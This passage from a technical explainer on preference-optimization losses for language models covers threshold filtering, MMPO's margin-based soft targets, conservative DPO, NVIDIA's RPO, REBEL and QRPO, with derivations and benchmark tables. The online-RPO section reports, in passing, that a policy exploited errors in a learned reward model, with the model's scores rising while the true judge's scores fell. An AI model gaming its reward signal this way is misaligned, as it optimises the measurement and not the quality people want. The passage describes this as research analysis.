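The win rates hardly change across thresholds, with the best only 2.4 points ahead of the worst. Each figure comes from a single run, and the raw win rates alone have standard errors of up to 1.9 points. The amount of data, however, falls by a factor of 82. At the study's batch size of 32, one pass over the smallest set takes about 57 updates, while one over the largest would take about 4,600 without the cap of 2,000 updates per round.

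The 1,815 very clear pairs did as well as nearly 150,000 mixed ones. This could be strong support for filtering, or it could mean that the number and quality of pairs made little difference in this setting, and a few dozen updates on almost any sensible pairs were enough. A run on 1,815 pairs drawn at random from the largest set would help to separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one. The mix of pairs also changed with the threshold, as GPT-4o's own answers were the preferred response in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest thresholds and 35–38% at the others.

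The sweep also doesn't show whether filtering is better than not filtering, because even the lowest threshold removes ties. Tsai and colleagues note that Rosset and colleagues compared the two directly in their own setup and found that filtering helped. Once ties are removed, though, the exact threshold seems to matter little, at least for the model and judge used in the sweep.

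## The margin as a target probability: MMPO

Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the quality margin into a soft label, normally between 0.5 and 1, and trains the model to predict that probability. Offsets, weights and filters all leave the label at 1, as if the preferred response were certain to win. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different method.

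### From margin to soft target

Nobody knows the true rewards that the Bradley-Terry model compares, but a rating margin is a rough measurement of their difference. MMPO assumes that the two are proportional:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \gamma\, m$$

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the target probability:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma\, m)$$

The developer chooses $\gamma$, which converts rating points into units of reward. (It has nothing to do with SimPO's $\gamma$.)

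DPO's loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, is the cross-entropy for a label of exactly 1. For a label of $p$, the cross-entropy has one term for each ordering of the pair:

$$L = -p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, weighted by $p$. The second is the DPO loss with the two responses swapped, weighted by $1-p$. If the margin gives $p = 0.73$, the total equals the average DPO loss over 100 votes that split 73 to 27.

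The loss is not unique to MMPO. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), earlier work used it with reward differences from a separate reward model, and one form of NVIDIA's RPO is mathematically equivalent.

### Why the minimum is finite

The derivative of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and the derivative of $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ is $-\sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative of the whole loss is therefore

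$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -p\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) + (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - p = \sigma(\Delta) - \sigma(\gamma m)$$

The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so this derivative is negative when Δ is below $\gamma m$, zero when Δ equals $\gamma m$, and positive when Δ is above it. The loss for one pair therefore has a single minimum at $\Delta = \gamma m$, which is finite whenever the margin and $\gamma$ are finite. Gradient descent scales its update by $\sigma(\gamma m) - \sigma(\Delta)$, widening the gap when Δ is below $\gamma m$ and narrowing it when Δ is above.

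The loss is at its minimum when the difference between the two responses' log-ratios is $\gamma m / \beta$. Doubling $\gamma$ or halving $\beta$ therefore doubles this difference. In their 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.1 and $\beta$ to 0.01, so the target log-ratio difference for a margin of one point was 110.

The proof covers one pair in isolation, and a network has to fit thousands of pairs with the same parameters. But the targets don't contradict one another when the margins come from scores for single responses. Suppose three responses to a prompt are rated 9, 8 and 2, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The targets for Δ are 0.5 between the first two and 3 between the last two, which add up to the target of 3.5 between the first and the last. IPO sets a target of one half for all three pairs, and no set of implicit rewards can meet all three.

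### Choosing γ

If $\gamma$ is 0, every target is 0.5 and the loss is lowest at Δ = 0. Training starts there, so the policy doesn't change. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the target for any pair with a positive margin goes to 1 and the loss for that pair becomes DPO's, while ties keep a target of 0.5. Kim and colleagues call $\gamma$ the rationality coefficient. It describes an imaginary annotator who chooses at random when $\gamma$ is 0 and always picks the higher-reward response when $\gamma$ is infinite.

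They tuned $\gamma$ for accuracy on held-out comparisons and arrived at quite different values:

| Data | Model | $\gamma$ | Target at $m=1$ | Target at $m=2$ | Target at $m=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 2B | 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.988 | over 0.999 |
| UltraFeedback | 7B and 8B | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.900 | over 0.999 |
| SHP | 2B | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.574 | 0.741 |
| SHP | 7B | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.891 |

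The much lower values for SHP make sense, because a lead of one or two votes on Reddit is weak evidence of quality. It is harder to explain why the best value also depends on model size. $\gamma$ is also a training setting, like the learning rate. If it only described how GPT-4's ratings relate to preferences, it should be the same for both models trained on UltraFeedback. Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward, so the best $\gamma$ by that measure may not give the most realistic probabilities.

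Vote counts also make it less plausible that reward is proportional to margin. In about a quarter of SHP's comparisons, the margin is between 27 and 43,000 votes. With $\gamma = 0.3$, a margin of 27 already gives a target of 0.9997, and a margin of 43,000 puts the minimum at Δ = 12,900, a finite value that no training run will reach. For these pairs MMPO is practically the same as DPO, unless the developer first compresses the margins, for instance with a logarithm as in some of ODPO's experiments.

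### Offset and soft target compared

Pair A has ratings of 9 and 8, and pair B has ratings of 9 and 2. They show how a soft target differs from an offset. With $\gamma = 0.5$, MMPO's target probabilities are 0.622 for pair A and 0.971 for pair B. The table compares MMPO's push on each pair with ODPO's, using $\alpha = 0.5$ for ODPO so that its offsets equal the reward margins at which MMPO stops pushing.

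| Pair | MMPO's stopping point | MMPO's push at Δ = 0 | MMPO's push at Δ = 2 | ODPO's push at Δ = 0 | ODPO's push at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Δ = 0.5 | 0.122 | −0.258 | 0.622 | 0.182 |
| B | Δ = 3.5 | 0.471 | 0.090 | 0.971 | 0.818 |

At Δ = 2, MMPO narrows the gap for pair A, which is past its stopping point, and widens the gap for pair B, which has not reached its own. ODPO has no stopping point, so it widens both gaps. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes ODPO and SimPO as a single loss with a "target margin", but this loss keeps widening the gap after it passes the target.

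The methods also differ before training has changed Δ. DPO's push on pair A is 0.5, ODPO's is stronger, and MMPO's is only 0.122. This gives developers a reason to prefer MMPO if they don't want to penalise a good response for losing narrowly. Like ODPO, though, MMPO does not account for absolute quality.

### Conservative DPO

Soft targets don't require graded scores. Conservative DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, gives every pair the same one:

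$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is MMPO's loss with $p = 1-\varepsilon$ for every pair. The minimum is at $\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.2 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 1.4 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so pairs A and B have the same stopping point. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, developers use the method by passing a single `label_smoothing` value between 0 and 0.5 to the trainer.

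Conservative DPO assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, say because an annotator clicked the wrong button, whereas MMPO assumes that errors are more likely when the responses are close in quality. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models these two kinds of noise separately, as random flips and as uncertainty that depends on the reward margin. Real datasets presumably contain both. An annotator can click the wrong button even when the margin is very large, and MMPO gives such a pair a target close to 1.

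Conservative DPO also has a statistical flaw if the aim is to undo random flips. Suppose the first response is always better, but one label in ten is wrong. Without smoothing, the average label favours the first response with probability 0.9. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers this to 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which adds uncertainty to labels that were already noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the swapped term instead of adding it:

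$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In their tests with artificially corrupted preferences, it performed better than both DPO and conservative DPO. But it restores all of DPO's behaviour, including the infinite optimum for a pair whose clean label is always the same. Conservative DPO is better suited to limiting Δ, which is a different goal from removing label noise.

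### Reward models and single-response labels

The same MMPO formula works for reward models, because they use the same cross-entropy loss as DPO. Here Δ is the difference between the model's two rewards, $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Training pushes this difference towards $\gamma m$, which, unlike Llama 2's margin loss, also sets the scale of the rewards.

Kim and colleagues also sketch an extension to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. KTO's loss weights each response by a constant that depends on its label. They suggest replacing the constant with the sigmoid of the response's score minus the median score. If the median is 7, a response rated 9 gets a weight of 0.881 and one rated 7 gets 0.5.

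This is a weight, not a target probability. The proposal does not specify whether the difference is reversed for undesirable responses. Presumably it has to be, because otherwise a response rated 2 would get a weight of only 0.007, although it is a very clear example of what to avoid. The extension is appealing because it uses the level of each score, which the pairwise version of MMPO discards. The paper does not test the extension.

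### Results on chat quality

The experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated with ChatGPT. They then trained it with either DPO or MMPO for up to three passes over the preference data. The AI feedback came from about 61,000 UltraFeedback examples and the human feedback from 55,000 SHP comparisons.

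Earlier users of SHP had trained only on comparisons with large vote gaps. Kim and colleagues divided the comparisons into four equal groups by size of gap and sampled equally from each, so about a quarter of their pairs had a gap of two votes or less. This sampling gives a margin-based method more information to use and makes the data harder for DPO.

| Model | Preference data | SFT | DPO | MMPO |
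|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | not given | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

These are MT-bench scores out of ten. MMPO scored higher in every comparison, but on UltraFeedback its lead was between 0.01 and 0.17 points, which may be within the benchmark's noise. The reported scores also come from whichever checkpoint did best on MT-bench, so the same benchmark was used to select the checkpoints and to evaluate them.

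On SHP, DPO left the 7B model worse than it had been before preference training, while MMPO improved it by 0.39. Kim and colleagues suggest that DPO can sharply raise the likelihood of a comment that is only marginally better than the other one in its pair, or even slightly worse. MMPO gives such pairs a target probability close to 0.5, so a wrong label does little damage.

Kim and colleagues published these results in November 2024, using models that are all small by current standards. MMPO's lead over DPO was larger at 7B than at 2B, which they consider a promising sign for bigger models, but they lacked the computing resources to test any.

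### Filtering and smoothing as alternatives

If near-ties are the problem with SHP, a developer could delete them. Kim and colleagues tried this by training the 7B model with plain DPO only on pairs whose margin exceeded a threshold.

| Data | Training set | Share of pairs kept | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | MMPO, all pairs | 100% | 7.53 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, all pairs | 100% | 7.40 |
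| UltraFeedback | DPO, margin above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, margin above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO, margin above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |
| SHP | MMPO, all pairs | 100% | 7.23 |
| SHP | DPO, all pairs | 100% | 6.49 |
| SHP | DPO, margin above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| SHP | DPO, margin above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
| SHP | DPO, margin above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |

On SHP, the strictest filter raised DPO's score by 0.59 points, about four-fifths of MMPO's advantage. Most of that advantage therefore seems to come from not treating near-ties as certain, which a filter also achieves. MMPO still did slightly better, and it needs a value for $\gamma$ instead of a threshold.

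The UltraFeedback rows are puzzling. Removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores, which have no true winner, lowered the result by 0.47 points. Removing another 59% of the data then raised it by 0.14. Kim and colleagues say that filtering can discard valuable examples, but ties seem unlikely to be the most valuable ones. Differences in tuning or chance variation between runs seem more likely explanations, and either could also produce a gap of 0.13 between MMPO and DPO.

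Conservative DPO scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback with both $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, below plain DPO's 7.40, and IPO scored lower still. Conservative DPO and IPO both give every pair the same finite optimum. If Kim and colleagues tuned these baselines as carefully as MMPO, a finite optimum alone does not explain MMPO's results, and the grading of the targets must contribute.

### Calibration and overfitting

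A DPO or MMPO policy can also act as a reward model, because its implicit rewards rank responses. On RewardBench, MMPO raised average accuracy over DPO from 59.4 to 62.3 for Gemma 2B, from 73.0 to 75.6 for Gemma 7B and from 71.8 to 72.7 for Llama 3. Kim and colleagues reported the Gemma 7B result as the best for a model of that size in June 2024. That model gained most on the Prior Sets, which are test items from older human preference datasets, with a score of 67.7 against 58.3 for DPO. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across categories with one near-tie, but the 7B model scored lower on safety prompts with MMPO (71.1) than with DPO (73.7).

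Accuracy doesn't show whether a model's confidence is realistic, so the MMPO paper also reports expected calibration error on the Prior Sets, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error was 0.198 for the 7B DPO model and 0.097 for the MMPO model. Since the MMPO model was also nine points more accurate on these items, some of the improvement may reflect better rankings rather than more moderate confidence. Rescaling the DPO model's confidence after training would be a useful baseline, though it could not remove all of the error, because the model was overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others.

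Two SHP examples illustrate the difference. In the first, a Reddit user asked why Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films, was so bad at exterminating humans, and two replies scored 142 and 140. The DPO model gave the higher-scoring reply a preference probability of 0.96, and the MMPO model gave it 0.69. In the second, the replies scored 66 and 14. The DPO model gave the higher-scoring reply a probability of 0.24, and the MMPO model gave it 0.91. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to make the point, so they are little evidence of how often such differences occur.

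The team also tracked the 7B models over three epochs of training on UltraFeedback. For two epochs, the average Δ on held-out pairs rose gradually under both methods. In the third, it rose sharply under DPO and the model's MT-bench score fell, while under MMPO Δ stayed moderate and the score improved. One would expect this pattern if DPO's infinite optimum causes overfitting. However, the MMPO model's score dipped in the first epoch, which the team attributes to underfitting. Stopping DPO early avoids its late decline, and the reported DPO score of 7.40 already comes from its best checkpoint.

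Kim and colleagues tested separate reward models with a best-of-$n$ test, in which the SFT model writes $n$ answers to each MT-bench question and the reward model picks one. They used $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Reward model | Loss | $n = 16$ | $n = 64$ | $n = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Standard | 5.147 | 5.186 | 5.163 |
| 2B | MMPO | 5.066 | 5.106 | 5.278 |
| 7B | Standard | 7.353 | 7.403 | 7.403 |
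| 7B | MMPO | 7.347 | 7.425 | 7.447 |

A larger $n$ gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it overrates. The standard models stopped improving after 64 answers and the MMPO models did not, which fits the claim that soft targets make a reward model harder to exploit. But the differences are tiny, and at $n = 16$ the standard models were ahead at both sizes. On RewardBench, MMPO raised the reward models' averages from 63.6 to 65.7 at 2B and from 73.3 to 74.6 at 7B, though the 7B model lost 6.1 points on reasoning.

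### When most preferences are mild

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports less favourable results for this kind of loss. The paper calls the loss conservative DPO, but with a separate target for each pair it has the same form as MMPO. The experiments covered Reddit summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and planning tasks, and each pair had its own soft label from Google's PaLM 2-L model. The loss performed poorly when most of the labels were modestly confident.

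The paper's objection is that pulling Δ back wastes effort. If two responses are equally good, the target is 0.5 and the loss drags Δ towards 0, although a policy that favours either response would do no harm. The proposed alternative, geometric averaging, multiplies Δ by a factor that shrinks to zero for ties:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

For the same $\beta$, geometric averaging gives the same push as MMPO at Δ = 0, which is 0.122 for pair A and 0.471 for pair B. At Δ = 2 the push is 0.093 for pair A and 0.124 for pair B, so pair A's gap continues to widen slowly, whereas MMPO would narrow it. Like MMPO, geometric averaging pushes less on pairs with close scores, but it has no finite gap at which the push stops.

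The same paper illustrates the disagreement with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions and training data clustered around two of them, one with a lower reward than the other. The per-pair soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action was in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric averaging both moved probability to the high-reward region. The paper concludes that predicting preferences well and generating good responses are different objectives.

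That conclusion depends on the strength of the KL penalty. With accurate preference probabilities, the soft-label loss recovers the true reward differences, so the policy in the toy problem is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for the chosen penalty. The policy stays near the low-reward cluster because the penalty keeps it close to the data. DPO exaggerates the rewards, which is much like weakening the penalty. A developer using MMPO could get a similar result by raising $\gamma$ or lowering $\beta$.

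The language-model results are harder to dismiss, because geometric averaging did better without a stopping point. Like the SHP filtering results, they suggest that much of the benefit of soft targets may come from the smaller push on narrow pairs. Kim and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because none of their baselines keeps MMPO's initial push on each pair while removing its stopping point.

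## Fitting the policy to a reward model's scores

MMPO turns the margin between two ratings into a target for Δ. A developer with a reward model can set the target more directly by requiring the gap between the policy's two implicit rewards to match the gap between the reward model's two scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced this method as Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). Related methods use other loss functions or more responses per prompt, and one, QRPO, can learn from a single scored response.

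### RPO's loss

Most of the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. Language models wrote the responses, and a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 usually chose the preferred one. Most pairs therefore already had a score for each response, but DPO used only the order of the scores. NVIDIA also found that under DPO the probabilities of both responses kept falling as Δ grew, even when the preferred response was good. Long training tended to raise some benchmark scores and lower others.

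RPO's loss for one pair is

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,\Delta \;\|\; t\,\big], \qquad t = \eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the reward model's score, $\eta$ converts scores into units of implicit reward, and $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance that equals zero when Δ equals the target $t$. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, consider two distances. One is the squared error:

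$$\mathbb{D}^{\mathrm{sq}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta - t)^2$$

The other is the backward Bernoulli KL divergence. It converts both gaps into preference probabilities with the sigmoid and measures how far apart those are:

$$\mathbb{D}^{\mathrm{bwd}} = \sigma(t)\log\frac{\sigma(t)}{\sigma(\Delta)} + \big(1-\sigma(t)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(t)}{1-\sigma(\Delta)}$$

NVIDIA used this KL form for Nemotron-4 340B. Swapping the two responses reverses the signs of Δ and $t$ but doesn't change either distance, so RPO doesn't need a separate label for the better response.

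The push on Δ is $t - \Delta$ for the squared error and $\sigma(t) - \sigma(\Delta)$ for the KL form. Both are zero only at $\Delta = t$. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and a reward model scores the two responses in pair A at 9 and 8, and those in pair B at 9 and 2.

| Pair | Target $t$ | Squared error's push at Δ = 0 | Squared error's push at Δ = 2 | KL push at Δ = 0 | KL push at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
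| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.122 | −0.258 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.471 | 0.090 |

The squared error's gradient with respect to Δ has no upper limit, so pairs with the widest score gaps, or a single outlying score from the reward model, can dominate training. The KL form's gradient never exceeds 1 in size and almost vanishes once both probabilities are close to 1. With a target of 10 and Δ at 5, the gradient has size 5 under the squared error but only 0.007 under the KL form.

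### The same gradient as MMPO

The KL form of RPO and MMPO are the same algorithm when their targets agree. Let $p = \sigma(t)$. MMPO's loss is the cross-entropy between $p$ and the policy's preference probability, and a cross-entropy always splits into an entropy and a KL divergence:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta) = H(p) + \mathbb{D}^{\mathrm{bwd}}$$

The entropy $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ depends only on the target, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. If $\eta$ times the reward difference equals $\gamma m$, the MMPO and RPO losses differ only by this entropy and produce identical updates. At a perfect fit on pair A, MMPO's loss is 0.663 and RPO's is 0.

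Both losses accept margins from ratings, votes or a reward model, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other, after allowing for the quality of the scores.

### Other methods as special cases

Sun and colleagues use RPO to organise a larger group of methods, which differ in their choice of distance and target. The table lists the main cases and adds MMPO.

| Method | Distance | Target for Δ |
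|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinity for every pair |
| Conservative DPO | Backward KL | $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for every pair |
| IPO | Squared error | ½ for every pair |
| MMPO | Backward KL | $\gamma m$ |
| Reward-distillation DPO | Squared error | $\eta$ times the reward difference |
| DNO, exact version | Backward KL | Difference in expected win rate |

In the DPO row, every target probability equals 1, which is also the limit in which MMPO becomes DPO. Reward-distillation DPO, a 2024 method by Fisch and colleagues, trains the policy so that its implicit rewards reproduce the reward model's score differences. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

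Other methods fit less neatly. Sun and colleagues include SimPO with its margin set to zero, but they acknowledge that this requires a reference policy that is not a valid probability distribution. It also requires subtracting a term proportional to length, whereas SimPO divides by length. Their list omits ODPO, whose offset leaves the target at infinity. They also include SteerLM 2.0, a later version of a method that conditions on attribute scores.

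### What exact matching achieves

RPO has a theoretical justification that methods using offsets or weights lack. If the policy matches the reward model exactly on every pair of responses, it is the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective of RLHF.

The proof is short. Suppose that, for some prompt, the gap in implicit reward between any two responses equals $\eta$ times the gap in their scores. Then the quantity $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \eta\, r^*(x,y)$ has the same value for every response. Call that value $-c$ and solve for the policy:

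$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = e^{-c/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so $e^{-c/\beta}$ must equal $1/Z(x)$. This gives the closed form that DPO's derivation starts from, with $\eta\, r^*$ as the reward. $\beta$ and $\eta$ affect this optimum only through their ratio, $\beta/\eta$. With the squared error, doubling both multiplies the loss by four, so Sun and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 and tuned $\beta$. With the KL form they tuned both, because $\eta$ also determines how soon the sigmoid flattens out.

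The result relies on three premises, and real training satisfies none of them fully. One premise is coverage, which means that the data must link all the responses the policy could give. A dataset with two responses per prompt fixes only one difference per prompt. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data contains only the first two, with a target of 1 for the difference between their log-ratios. A policy with probabilities of 0.585, 0.215 and 0.2 matches the target and has zero loss. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9, which almost always gives the unscored response.

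Under DPO, the probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall, and a finite target for the gap Δ doesn't prevent this. NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the preferred response to both its DPO and its RPO training, which rewards the policy for keeping that response probable regardless of the gap.

Fitting the policy to the scores also assumes that the reward model is correct. A policy that matches the scores exactly reproduces the reward model's errors too. Errors that shift every score for a prompt by the same amount cancel, because the loss uses only differences between scores. But if the reward model overrates long answers, the error differs between responses and remains in the target.

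The proof also holds only if the policy can reach its targets. NVIDIA set $\eta$ to 1 and searched for $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a short run would probably not reach most targets, as in the HelpSteer2-Preference tests. When a policy cannot match the target for every pair, the choice of distance determines which mismatches remain. The squared error and the KL form have the same optimum, but Sun and colleagues found that the KL form gave consistently better models, which suggests that their runs stopped well short of that optimum.

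### REBEL and repeated rounds

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, also fits differences in reward. According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), it regresses the difference between two log-probability ratios on the difference between two rewards, using squared error. With a fixed reference policy, this is the squared-error form of RPO, and therefore also reward-distillation DPO. In its original form, however, REBEL runs in rounds, and each round's policy becomes the reference for the next.

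When the fit is repeated, each round at its optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalises, so after $N$ rounds the total factor is $\exp(Nr/\beta)$. A single round with a penalty of $\beta/N$ has the same optimum. For example, three rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ have the same optimal policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

The practical advantage is that each round requires a smaller change. The developer can also sample new responses between rounds, so the data keeps covering what the current policy writes. Sun and colleagues add that the developer can check the quality of each new reference policy, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the reward model.

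### More than two responses

A reward model can score any number of responses, and RPO can use several responses to the same prompt together. The KL form replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It applies one softmax to the scores times $\eta$ and another to the policy's implicit rewards, and the loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The unknown $\log Z(x)$ cancels because adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change a softmax.

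Suppose three responses have scores of 9, 8 and 2, and $\eta = 0.5$. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, so the policy's softmax gives each response a probability of one third.

| Score | Target share | Policy's share at the start | Push on log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.611 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 0.333 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.333 | −0.315 |

The response rated 8 gets a small push upwards, although it loses to the response rated 9. In pair A, it gets a push downwards because the 9 is its only competitor. Larger groups therefore help with the complaint that preference training penalises good responses that narrowly lose, as long as the groups also contain bad responses.

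In practice, the extra responses made little difference. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and treated Nemotron-4 340B's reward model as the true judge. They used its scores both to train the models and to decide whether each trained model's answers were better than those of the SFT model it started from. The table gives win rates on 805 AlpacaEval prompts for the KL form of RPO. The 8B figures are averages of three runs, and the 70B figures come from one.

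| Model | Offline, 2 responses | Offline, 4 responses | Online, 4 responses | Online, 4 responses, learnt reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 72.8% | 72.3% | 77.9% | 58.5% |
| 70B | 80.9% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 52.2% |

### Online RPO

In online RPO, the current policy generates the responses at every training step and the reward model scores them, but the loss is otherwise unchanged. This improves coverage where it is most needed, because if the policy drifts towards a response missing from the original data, it will soon generate that response and the reward model will score it.

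Online RPO is also close to reinforcement learning. As in REINFORCE, its gradient multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a number that depends on how well the response scored. When the loss uses squared error and compares each response with the average of the others in its group, the gradient matches that of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) up to a constant factor. In the 70B test, RLOO reached 76.1% and several of its runs crashed, while the KL form reached 85.5%.

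Online training raised the KL form's win rate by 4 to 6 points. But those runs optimised the true judge's scores, which is impossible when the true judge is a group of people. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the judge's preference labels and used it for online training. The win rates fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, compared with 50% for the SFT model. The reward model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell, so the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. When a developer has only preference labels, a poor reward model can therefore lower the win rate by far more than a graded loss is likely to raise it.

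Repeated rounds helped more than either extra responses or online sampling. The 70B model's win rate rose from 79.3% to 88.1% and then 92.2% over three offline rounds, and from 85.5% to 88.0% and then 93.8% over three online rounds. The same judge supplied the training scores and awarded the wins, so these figures measure how well each method optimises a given reward. People might not prefer the resulting answers to the same extent.

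### Nemotron-4 340B's three rounds of RPO

NVIDIA fine-tuned the model first on code and then on general tasks, trained it with DPO on 160,000 examples, and then ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 examples. The first round used the DPO checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference policy, and each later round used the checkpoint from the previous round.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
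|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The final model scored higher than the DPO checkpoint on every benchmark. Most of the improvement came in the first round, including a 16.5-point gain on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit formatting instructions. NVIDIA's report that the model kept improving with further rounds is true of only some benchmarks, since scores fell on HumanEval in the second round and on MT-Bench in the third.

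The table shows that RPO works at a very large scale and can improve a model that DPO has already trained. It doesn't show that RPO is better than DPO, because the RPO stages started from the DPO-trained model and used almost twice as many examples, with a looser quality filter on the preferred responses. The natural comparison would be three more rounds of DPO on the same 300,000 examples, but NVIDIA gives no results for this.

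### Why these methods need pairs

RPO needs pairs for the same reason as DPO, which is to cancel the normalising constant. For one response, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$$

If $Z(x)$ were known, a developer could train on the right-hand side one response at a time. Taking differences removes $Z(x)$ but also the absolute level of the scores.

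$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate by sampling. It equals the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference policy, and rare high-reward responses dominate that average. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising a response's reward by 1 multiplies its contribution by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. DRO (2024) trains a second network alongside the policy to learn the constant, but loses much of DPO's simplicity.

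### QRPO: quantiles instead of raw rewards

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that $Z$ has an exact formula. The starting point is that $Z(x)$ depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy, so it is easy to compute if that distribution is known. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces each reward with its quantile:

$$q(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big)$$

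The quantile of a response $y$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. A response that matches or beats 95% of them has a quantile of 0.95.

If rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One tenth of its responses fall in its bottom tenth, one tenth in the next, and so on, whatever the original rewards looked like. The constant is then a simple integral:

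$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

It is the same for every prompt. QRPO can therefore fit each response separately with a squared error:

$$\left(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

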